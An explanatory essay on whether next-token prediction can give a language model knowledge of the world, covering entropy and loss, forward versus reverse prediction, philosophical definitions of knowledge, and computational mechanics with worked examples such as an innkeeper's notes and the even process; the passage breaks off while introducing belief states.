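# Can next-token prediction yield knowledge of the world, and what do other directions of learning add?

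## What is next-token prediction, and in what other directions can a model learn?

Next-token prediction is the task of estimating what comes next in a text from what came before. A token is a small unit of text, usually a word or a piece of one, and a language model is a program that gives every possible next token a probability. The companies behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a model on this task, over trillions of tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

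Researchers disagree about how much this training can teach a model beyond knowledge of text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what its speaker intends to communicate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes the debate as central to the field.

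Next-token prediction on a large body of text is only the first stage of training for current AI systems, so their achievements do not settle whether it can yield knowledge of the world. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes two common later stages. In fine-tuning, developers continue with the same objective on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the expected score while penalising large departures from the earlier model. The scores provide information that the original text lacked, because they evaluate the model's own answers.

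Many systems can also use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described adding tools to some of its reinforcement learning environments. When such a system solves a hard problem, its success may be due to its training text, the rewards, the tools or some mixture. Clearer evidence about next-token prediction has to come from mathematics or from models trained only on that task.

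### Tokens and the chain rule

Tokens are often whole words, but they can also be parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a sentence that has reached "process of knowledge" with the token "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification", and so on.

The usual way to build a token vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new unit. Baptista and colleagues give the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede, which shortens the string from eight symbols to three. Real vocabularies have from about ten thousand to a few hundred thousand tokens.

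A sequence is an ordered list of tokens. As a very small example, suppose an innkeeper knows each morning whether the bridge into town is closed, and leaves a guest a two-word note that never mentions the bridge. Out of every twelve mornings, the innkeeper leaves the following notes.

| Note | Bridge closed | Bridge open | All mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave early | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave late | 0 | 4 | 4 |
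| Return early | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return late | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The probability of the note "Leave early" is 4/12. There is another way to reach that number, one word at a time. The first word is "Leave" on 8 mornings of 12, and on 4 of those 8 the second word is "early". Multiplying 8/12 by 4/8 gives 4/12 again. This is the chain rule of probability, and for a sequence of any length it reads:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

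The vertical bar means "given". Each factor on the right is a next-token probability.

The rule is exact for every source of sequences, so a model with the right next-token probability in every context also has the right probability for every complete text. Predicting the next token is therefore mathematically the same goal as modelling whole documents, although people sometimes say that a language model "only" predicts the next token, as if that were more modest. A model may still fall short of this goal.

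### Loss and entropy

Training uses a measure of how bad each prediction was, called the loss. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. It is zero if that probability was 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) if it was 1/2, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If nine options are equally likely and a predictor has no way to choose among them, its loss is ln 9 nats.

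The average of this quantity is the cross-entropy loss. Write P for the true distribution of texts and Q for the model's. For any single text x,

−ln Q(x) = −ln P(x) + ln (P(x) / Q(x))

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from P turns the first term on the right into the entropy of the source, H(P), and the second into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which measures how far the model is from the truth. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives the result as a one-line proposition:

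expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Entropy is therefore the lowest average loss any predictor of the source can reach, and any loss above it is error that a better model could remove. For the innkeeper's notes, the entropy is about 1.29 nats per note. A model that gave all four notes equal probability would have an expected loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats, and the difference of 0.10 nats is its divergence from the true distribution.

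In practice, developers have only a finite collection of texts, which they treat as a sample from P. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that simply storing the sample would not work, because every sentence outside the collection would then have probability zero. A neural network uses the same parameters in all contexts, so what it learns in one context carries over to similar contexts that are not in the collection.

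The next-token loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a model can be badly wrong in rare situations without raising its average loss much. And, as Aboulalaâ points out, no term in the loss refers to the world. If the innkeeper wrote "Leave early" by mistake on a morning when the guest could have slept in, a model that gave the note a high probability would still incur a low loss. A high probability means that a text is typical, and a typical text can be false. We can't tell from the formula alone whether a model has to represent the world to get its probabilities right.

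The entropy of a real language is also unknown, but we can bound it. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn, trying again until the guess was right. Given the 100 preceding letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon estimated from such scores that ordinary literary English has an entropy of about one bit (0.69 nats) per letter, compared with 4.76 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. Researchers can now use a language model instead of a person. The model's average loss is an upper bound on the true entropy, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes, because the loss is the entropy plus the divergence, which is never negative.

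### Forward, reverse and inference

The guest who reads the innkeeper's notes can ask three different kinds of question about them.

Forward prediction estimates the next item of a sequence from the items before it. If the guest has read only "Leave", the probability that "early" follows is 4/8, or 1/2.

Reverse prediction, also called retrodiction, estimates an earlier item from the items after it. Suppose rain has washed out the first word of a note and left "early". Five of twelve notes end in "early", and four of those five begin with "Leave", so the probability that the missing word is "Leave" is 4/5.

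Inference estimates the hidden cause of an observation. Here the guest has the whole note, "Leave early", and wants to know whether the bridge is closed. The bridge was closed on three of the four mornings with that note, so the probability that it is closed is 3/4. The state of the bridge is a latent variable because it affects the notes but does not appear in them.

A guest with enough old notes could find the first two answers by counting. Counting can't answer the third, because the notes don't record whether the bridge was closed. The guest would also need, for example, to watch the bridge for a few mornings, or to know already how often it closes and what the innkeeper writes when it does. With that knowledge, the guest can use Bayes' rule. The bridge is closed on 3/12 of mornings, the innkeeper always writes "Leave early" on those mornings, and the note appears on 4/12 of all mornings,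 so the probability that the bridge is closed given that note is 3/12 divided by 4/12, or 3/4.

The boundaries between the directions depend partly on how the data is arranged. If the innkeeper kept a logbook and wrote "closed" or "open" after each note, predicting that last word would be ordinary forward prediction, and it would have the same answer as the inference about the bridge. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that changing the order of the data, and what the model receives as context, lets a model learn different conditional distributions with the same next-token objective. Ordinary text is sometimes already arranged this way, as when a murder mystery names the culprit on its last page. But much of what matters about the world is never written down next to the text it influenced.

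### Why direction ought not to matter

Reverse prediction needs only the same text in the opposite order. The chain rule gives the same probability from either end. Starting from the last word of the note, the probability is 5/12 times 4/5, or 4/12, as before.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, apply this to neural networks by feeding a model each sequence in reverse, so that it predicts the previous token instead of the next. They illustrate the effect on the loss with a language of 81 equally likely sentences of the form A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and CD is their two-digit product, with a leading zero where necessary.

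In forward order, A and B could each be any of nine digits, so an ideal predictor has a loss of ln 9, about 2.2 nats, on each. C and D then follow by multiplication, so its loss on them is zero.

The sentence 3 × 4 = 12, read backward, begins with its final digit, D. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so the loss on D is ln (81/12), about 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve have 1 as their tens digit, C (2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2), so the loss on C is ln 3, about 1.1. Only one of those four has 4 as its second factor, B, so the loss on B is ln 4, about 1.39. The first factor, A, must then be 3, so its loss is zero.

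| Token | Loss forward (nats) | Loss backward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| B = 4 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| C = 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| D = 2 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Whole sentence | 4.39 | 4.39 |

The totals agree, apart from rounding in the separate rows, because each is the negative logarithm of the same probability, 1/81. The split of the backward loss varies between sentences. In 7 × 7 = 49, the final 9 has a loss of about 3.0 nats and the 4 adds another 1.39. Both factors are then certain, so the total is again 4.39.

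Shannon noticed in 1951 that blocks of letters have the same entropy in a language as in the same language written backwards, because reversing a block does not change its probability. He also tested a person on the reverse task, guessing the letter before the ones already known. He reported that this was "subjectively much more difficult", but the scores were only slightly worse. On samples of 101 letters, the first guess was right 70 times forward and 66 times in reverse, and 4 letters took more than eight guesses forward, compared with 9 in reverse.

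One subject and about a hundred letters in each direction are too little data to establish a difference. A difference in these scores also wouldn't contradict the theorem, which concerns logarithmic loss rather than the number of correct guesses. For the 81 products, a perfect guesser has the same loss in both directions, but gets an average of 2.22 of the four digits right at the first attempt working forward and 1.95 working backward.

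Papadopoulos and colleagues found slightly lower losses in models trained to predict forward than in models trained to predict backward. Since the entropy is the same in both directions, the identity for expected loss implies that this gap must come from the divergence, which reflects what the model has failed to learn. The products suggest how that could happen. A forward predictor reaches the ideal loss once it can multiply, while a backward one has to work out which pairs of factors could have given an answer. These two skills need not be equally easy to learn, even though the total entropy is the same.

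## When does a prediction count as knowledge?

A low loss means that a model predicts text well. Whether the model also knows anything about the world depends on how knowledge is defined. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which is about how to evaluate what language models know, notes that the field still lacks a common practical definition. Existing definitions range from very weak to very demanding, and the same next-token predictor can meet one but not another.

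### Mutual information

One of the weakest candidates is mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if X and Y are independent. It is also the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X, which is often easier to calculate.

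The innkeeper's bridge is closed on 3 mornings of 12, so the entropy of its state is 0.56 nats. Three of the four notes appear only when the bridge is open, so reading any of them removes all the uncertainty. "Leave early", which appears on a third of mornings, raises the probability of closure from 1/4 to 3/4, which leaves the entropy at 0.56 nats. The average entropy after reading a note is therefore a third of 0.56, or 0.19 nats, so a note provides on average 0.37 nats of information about the bridge.

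In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) considered whether mutual information could serve as a physical definition of knowledge. For example, a computer inside a shipping container might use a camera to find an object and store its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory would have high mutual information with the object's location, however the computer encodes it.

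But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where photons excite electrons and break chemical bonds. In principle, the case ends up with a lot of information about the location too. A rock has perfect mutual information with itself, but we wouldn't want to say that it knows its own structure.

Flint tried to repair the definition by counting only the information in a system's stable high-level states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. This excludes the marks left by stray photons, but not a camera that merely stores every image. Processing a record can't add information about what it recorded, so replacing hours of footage with even an accurate map made from it never increases the system's mutual information with its surroundings and usually reduces it.

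The innkeeper's notes have the same problem. The slip of paper carries 0.37 nats of information about the bridge, and a guest who infers from it that the bridge is probably closed has no more information than the slip carries. A next-token predictor qualifies just as easily, because any internal state from which we could recover the note carries the same 0.37 nats, whether or not the model has used the note. Mutual information seems necessary for knowledge but far from sufficient.

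The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can use the information. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) gives the example of a video of a falling tree, encrypted so that the viewer cannot decode it. The file depends on what happened to the tree, but the viewer doesn't observe the fall by watching it. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) narrows the definition to information that a system needs to maintain its own existence. This narrower definition suits a bacterium looking for food better than a language model. A company can keep a model running whether the model's statements about chemistry are true or false, so hardly any of the model's information about chemistry would count.

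Flint also tried defining knowledge by its effect on action, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart has used its camera to plan for a right-hand turn, and someone changes the turn to a left-hand one at the last moment. The go-kart will do worse than if it had approached a left-hand turn from the start, and how much worse measures how much it had learned about the course. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well in both cases, so by this measure it has learned nothing, even if it carries a recorder full of sensor data.

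A language model passes this test easily. After reading half of a French novel, it will predict the rest of a German contract worse than if it had read the contract from the beginning. But a program that only counts words would also pass, so we can't tell from a pass whether a system has learned about the world or just about the text in front of it. The test can also be too strict. In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. It would be strange to deny that the map contained knowledge.

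### Accuracy and justification

A traditional definition in philosophy is that knowledge is justified true belief. Justification is there to exclude lucky guesses.

Some reinforcement learning researchers have proposed that knowledge consists entirely of predictions. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, argues that "my keys are in my pocket" amounts to the prediction that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. Ring builds such predictions from general value functions, each of which predicts a discounted sum of some future signal under a given way of behaving. By this standard, a pure next-token predictor's knowledge of keys would be limited to what people write about them, because it makes no predictions about the results of reaching into a pocket.

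Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, ask what a prediction needs besides accuracy to count as knowledge. They treat accuracy as the counterpart of truth, and argue that it can't also serve as justification.

Accuracy is always accuracy over some set of situations. In an example adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a driver passes through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver's way of recognising barns is unreliable in this district, though it is reliable at home. Nothing in the world determines which set of situations we ought to use. The same is true of a language model's loss, which is an average over the texts its developers chose.

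The other reason comes from data on a robotic arm. Kearney and Pilarski trained two general value functions to predict the elbow motor's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The two differed only in how they represented their inputs. One function's predictions rose and fell before the angle did. The other's followed the current angle, yet had lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

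This can happen because most moments resemble the ones just before them. A collision alarm that switches on just after each collision begins and off just after it ends is right nearly all the time, but it never warns the driver before a collision.

In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) show what happens when other predictions depend on one of these trackers. They begin with a thought experiment about a signal that switches between off and on. In it, an estimator that repeats the signal's previous value has a lower error than one that anticipates the changes. They then put an agent in a square pen in Minecraft, where it received 100 pixels from its view and a signal for whether it was touching anything. The agent had to learn whether reaching forward would let it touch something.

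One version of the agent learned this from a detailed encoding of its inputs. The other had a single constant input, so its prediction could only drift up while the agent was touching a wall and down while it wasn't. The second version scored better on a standard measure of error.

Both versions then used their touch prediction as the target for two more predictions, about whether the agent would be able to touch something after turning left or right. Both had adequate inputs for these predictions. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the version built on the tracker predicted a wall on the agent's right before the agent had turned, and a wall on its left while it was turning away.

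The Minecraft scores are weaker evidence against accuracy as a test of knowledge than they seem. The error measure estimates how close a learner is to the best it can do with its own inputs, and a learner with one constant input can easily get close. The robotic arm experiment is stronger evidence because it compared predictions with what the motor actually did. Kearney and colleagues suggest examining which of the learner's inputs have acquired large and stable weights instead. This distinguished the tracker from the useful prediction, but only in one simple room and against a deliberately poor learner.

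In text, a tracker can never have a lower expected loss than a perfect next-token predictor, but it can beat an imperfect one, and all real models are imperfect. For example, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of words that have already appeared in a document, which requires very little understanding of the subject. We therefore can't assume that two models with the same loss are equally useful for anything else.

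### Epistemologists' definitions applied to language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophers and worked out what each would require of a language model.

- On the first, from Crispin Sartwell, the model must have a true belief, and it must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
- Robert Nozick's version, as they present it, is justified true belief, with a looser notion of belief. The model has to be able to give a rationale, or researchers have to be able to trace one.
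- Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and not analysable into parts. The nearest equivalent in a model would be a separate store of known facts, which nobody had found.
- Linda Zagzebski requires that the belief come from intellectual virtue, which for a model means that only truthfulness leads it to the belief.
- For J. L. Austin, knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. This is a weaker form of the first definition, since the consequences need only be relevant and probably true.

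They tested three of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. Its answers included that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet Sartwell's definition. It meets Nozick's because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked, and Austin's because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases.

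The failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. Most people would also answer "no" if asked whether mammals lay eggs, since almost none do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had further training after next-token prediction, so its successes don't clearly show what next-token prediction can teach on its own.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom accepted it, as did 57% of computer scientists. It is among the hardest to test because it concerns why the model reached an answer. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

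Later work has looked for more specific conditions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief should be accurate, coherent with other beliefs, uniform and in use. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) suggests the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, in which a common internal state must cause a whole family of related answers. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examines how a model's confidence responds to evidence of varying relevance and credibility, and finds departures from Bayesian reasoning.

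A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the right one. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate. A good explanation is also rather weak evidence that a model's answer is justified. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes models that act correctly but give incorrect explanations, and compares these cases to beliefs that are true by luck.

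### Wolpert's inference devices

Sartwell's definition, as Fierro and colleagues formalise it, requires a knower to believe every consequence of its beliefs. Many formal logics of knowledge have the same requirement. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the example of a person who learns the product of two huge primes. The product determines the primes, so according to these logics the person knows them without doing any calculation. The same logics imply that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the sunlight. Wolpert instead bases his formalisation of knowledge on the ability to answer questions.

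Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and let u be one of them. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function, X(u), gives the question the device faces and any other details of its preparation. The conclusion function, Y(u), gives the device's answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. Both functions depend on u because the device is part of the universe.

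Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as the state of a bridge on a certain day. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ

So for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", there must be a way to prepare the device that guarantees the right answer. Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. With the bridge as Γ, it looks like this:

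| History | Setup | Answer | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | Closed |
| b | 2 | No | Closed |
| c | 1 | No | Open |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and the device answers "Is the bridge closed?" correctly in both. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers "no" to "Is the bridge open?" The device therefore infers the state of the bridge. Its second success comes easily, because the bridge is never open when the device has setup 2. Wolpert acknowledges that the definition gives a device credit even for answers that are right by accident.

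The definition applies regardless of when Γ occurs. If Γ is a later event and the device answers beforehand, the inference is a prediction. If Γ is an earlier event, the inference is a retrodiction, a category that includes memory. Observation and control also have this form, though in control the device helps bring about the value of Γ. Forward and reverse prediction are therefore the same mathematical relation applied to different quantities.

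Wolpert proves that no device can infer everything. The argument is short:

1. Take any device, and let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y.
2. One possible value of Γ is −1. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to −1?"
3. In every history with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 if and only if Y(u) is −1.
4. No history satisfies this. If the conclusion is 1, the condition requires it to be −1, and if it is −1, the condition requires it to be 1.

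Nobody can correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" with a yes or a no. Wolpert extends the point to the outside world. If a device says yes at eleven o'clock, its answer has physical effects, so the histories in which it says yes lead to a certain set of states of the universe at noon. If the question is whether the universe will be outside that set, the device can't answer correctly. This holds even if the universe is deterministic and the device has unlimited computing power. It contradicts Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future, at least if that intellect is part of the universe.

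If we treat a language model's prompt as the setup and a "yes" or "no" token as the conclusion, the theorem applies to the model. But it applies equally to people, and to both retrodiction and prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer one direction of learning over another.

The definition is more helpful than the theorem because it ties knowledge to a range of questions, but it requires guaranteed answers, which is too strict for most language. A guest who concludes that the bridge is closed whenever the note says "Leave early" is right on 11 of 12 mornings, so by that standard the guest does not infer the state of the bridge. Wolpert also defines a graded version, which scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one and averages the best expected score for each question. The guest scores 0.83, while someone who ignores the notes and always assumes that the bridge is open scores 0.5.

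Some of the limits are much weaker in the graded version. Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other if their setups can occur in any combination, but when inference is graded, both can score arbitrarily close to 1 unless their setups are also statistically independent.

### Knowledge without direct acquaintance

None of these definitions requires a knower to have seen what it knows about. Bender and Koller argue that form alone can't teach meaning, which suggests that some kind of contact is necessary. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages without ever observing life on land.

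In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply that the octopus might well come to know about the islands. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is any knowledge from which someone successfully infers further knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from these observations that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred the law of gravity from Kepler's result. Kepler's conclusion was evidence for Newton, although it was itself an inference. Physicists who study quarks likewise see only numbers and graphs on a screen. Gomes and Shyam argue that if knowledge can pass along such chains, it can also pass from people to a model through writing. They make an exception for practical skills such as riding a bicycle.

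They add that people have learned more about chess and protein folding by using information that AI systems produced, and that this information was therefore evidence, and so knowledge. The step from evidence to knowledge seems weak, because a thermometer reading is evidence for the person who reads it, but the thermometer doesn't know the temperature. The argument from chains of inference is better, though it depends on each link being reliable, and a model can learn a common error as easily as a common fact.

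Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, doesn't dispute that a model's words can refer to the world, but distinguishes this from the ability to detect and repair new errors. Suppose a laboratory instrument and a text-only model both output "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." If the instrument is faulty, its calibration records and test standards can expose the error. The model may have produced the number because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports.

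Reynolds grants that the model can inherit some reliability from the checks that past writers made. But once training is over, changes in the world can't affect the output of a text-only model. Search tools, sensors and the ability to run code each give such changes a route to the output for some tasks. Reynolds predicts that each will help mainly on tasks that need that particular route, so search would help most when the model lacks a record. Reynolds proposes these ideas for experiments and doesn't report results.

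### Three graded tests

The definitions differ on what knowledge is, but together they suggest three tests for a predictor. Each test is harder than the one before, and a model can pass any of them by degrees.

**The state carries the information.** Researchers can check this by training a simple second program to read the quantity from the model's internal state. Success shows little about the model if the program could have read the quantity just as easily from the input text. For example, after the innkeeper's note, a state that only stores the two words carries all 0.37 nats of information about the bridge.

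**The information helps answer questions other than the one the model was trained on.** To pass this test, a model trained to continue the innkeeper's notes would have to use the same internal state, with little or no further training, to estimate whether the bridge is closed or whether a baker from across the river will deliver bread. The Minecraft tracker fails because its touch prediction did not help with learning what lay to the left or right.

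**The information survives changed conditions.** Suppose floods now close the bridge on 6 mornings of 12 instead of 3, but the innkeeper still writes "Leave early" on every morning when the bridge is closed and on one in nine when it is open. After that note, the probability that the bridge is closed is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/9), or 9/10. A model that has stored only the old answer will still give 3/4. A model that separately represents how often the bridge closes and what the innkeeper writes in each case can calculate 9/10 as soon as it learns about the floods.

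## What must an ideal predictor represent about the process behind its data?

Suppose the innkeeper leaves a note every morning, and the bridge usually stays closed for several days once it closes. "Leave early" notes will then tend to come in runs. A guest who has read the past week's notes can predict tomorrow's better by estimating whether the bridge is closed, even if nobody asks about the bridge. If the bridge opened and closed at random each day, the guest could forget the old notes and predict tomorrow's just as well.

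Computational mechanics, which began as a study of prediction in chaotic systems, is a general theory of what a perfect predictor has to remember.

### Causal states

The theory groups pasts by what they imply about the future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future, however long:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2) for every future

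A process's epsilon-machine consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving from one to another as each symbol appears. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so a predictor can discard past symbols and keep only the current state.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal states, and that no summary that predicts equally well is smaller. They measure size by the entropy of the state, which is the average amount of information about the past that the predictor has to store. The argument goes like this:

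1. By definition, the causal state gives the same probabilities for the future as the whole past does. No summary of the past can do better than that.
2. Take some other summary that predicts equally well, and suppose it puts pasts from two different causal states into one group. Its prediction for that group is then an average of two different distributions. Averaging them adds uncertainty about the future, so the summary would predict worse than the causal states after all.
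3. Each of its groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state, which means that knowing the group is enough to know the causal state.
4. If one quantity determines another, the second can't have more entropy than the first. The causal states are therefore at least as small as the other summary.

The smallest summary is also unique, except for renaming the states or reassigning pasts that have probability zero. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of the causal states.

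The theorems assume that the symbols come from a discrete set and that the process's probabilities stay the same over time. They also assume that the predictor has the exact probabilities and no information except the past. Language changes over time, and no real model has the exact probabilities, so the theorems describe an ideal that language models can only approach.

The name "causal state" is a little misleading, because Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" only in David Hume's weak sense, that one kind of event regularly follows another. In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi (2014) say it isn't clear whether these states are causal in a stronger sense, and they keep the name because the alternatives are more awkward.

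Causal states are defined by what the past predicts about the whole future, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the difference matters. A sequence repeats a three-digit pattern of 0, 1 and a digit chosen at random each time, either 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. Either way, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 following "10". A predictor that treated the two cases alike could predict the next digit as well as possible, but would predict the one after it badly.

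Shalizi and Shalizi show that a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the whole future if it gives the right probabilities for the next symbol and a predictor can always compute the new summary from the old one and the latest symbol. This applies directly to recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. It applies less clearly to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has access to every token in its context, so it could compute the state afresh each time instead of updating a summary. We need experiments to find out what transformers do.

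### The even process

The even process is a standard example of a simple hidden rule. It repeatedly tosses a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails, so 1s always come in blocks of even length. A reader sees only the 0s and 1s. The process has two causal states, which depend on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

| Causal state | What comes next | Share of the time |
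|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | 0 (probability 1/2, state stays even) or 1 (probability 1/2, state becomes odd) | 2/3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 1 (certain, state becomes even) | 1/3 |

The process moves from the even state to the odd state on half of its visits to the even state, and always returns on the next step. It therefore spends half as much time in the odd state as in the even state, which gives shares of 1/3 for odd and 2/3 for even.

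Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013), in *Exact Complexity*, calculate how random the process is and how much a predictor has to store. In the even state the next symbol has an entropy of one bit, and in the odd state it has none. The entropy rate, which is the lowest possible average loss per symbol, is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or 2/3 of a bit. The stored information is the entropy of the state itself:

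−(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) = log₂ 3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits

A process's entropy rate is different from the amount of information its predictor must store. Predicting fair coin tosses requires no memory, even though their entropy rate is one bit per symbol. An endlessly repeating 0101 has an entropy rate of zero, but its predictor must store one bit to predict the next symbol.

Suppose that a predictor receives only a fixed number of past symbols. If this window contains a 0, the predictor can determine the state by counting the 1s after the last 0. If the window contains only 1s, it doesn't show whether the block began an even or an odd number of symbols ago. Crutchfield and colleagues derive a formula for the lowest possible loss for each window.

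| Past symbols visible | Lowest possible loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9183 |
| 1 | 0.8742 |
| 2 | 0.7925 |
| 4 | 0.7296 |
| 10 | 0.6745 |
| 20 | 0.6669 |
| Unlimited | 0.6667 |

For example, a window of ten symbols contains only 1s one time in 32. The predictor can then use only the overall shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which raises its loss from 0.667 to 0.918 bits on average. Spread over all windows, the extra 0.25 bits adds about 0.008 bits per symbol, which is the difference between the ten-symbol row and the last row.

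A block of 1s longer than the window will eventually appear, however long the window is. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) notes that no model with a fixed window can generate the even process, and that the extra loss disappears only as the window grows without bound. But a predictor that remembers only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even has no extra loss once it has seen a 0.

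By contrast, the golden mean process never produces two 0s in a row. After a 1, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and after a 0, the next symbol is always 1. The last symbol is therefore enough to predict the next one as well as possible. Like the even process, it has two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the two processes have the same entropy rate and stored information. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) calls them qualitatively different because the even process has statistical dependencies of unlimited range.

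The two processes also differ in how much the past reveals about the future. For the even process, the mutual information between past and future is 0.918 bits, the same amount a perfect predictor must store. For the golden mean process it is only 0.25 bits, though a perfect predictor must still store 0.918. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the stored information is never less than the mutual information. Measuring the mutual information therefore gives only a lower bound on how much a perfect predictor must store.

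A predictor can learn rules like that of the even process from the sequence alone. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm starts with a single state and adds another only when a statistical test shows that the existing states predict badly. Given enough data from the even process, it found the correct two states and transitions. But training on the loss only weakly favors learning the full rule. Predicting from only the last 20 symbols adds just 0.0002 bits per symbol to the loss, so a model could get very close to the ideal loss without learning the rule for long blocks.

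### Belief states

A predictor that starts reading in the middle of a sequence doesn't know the current state, even if it knows all the rules. The best it can do is to keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it with Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(symbol seen, move to j | state i)

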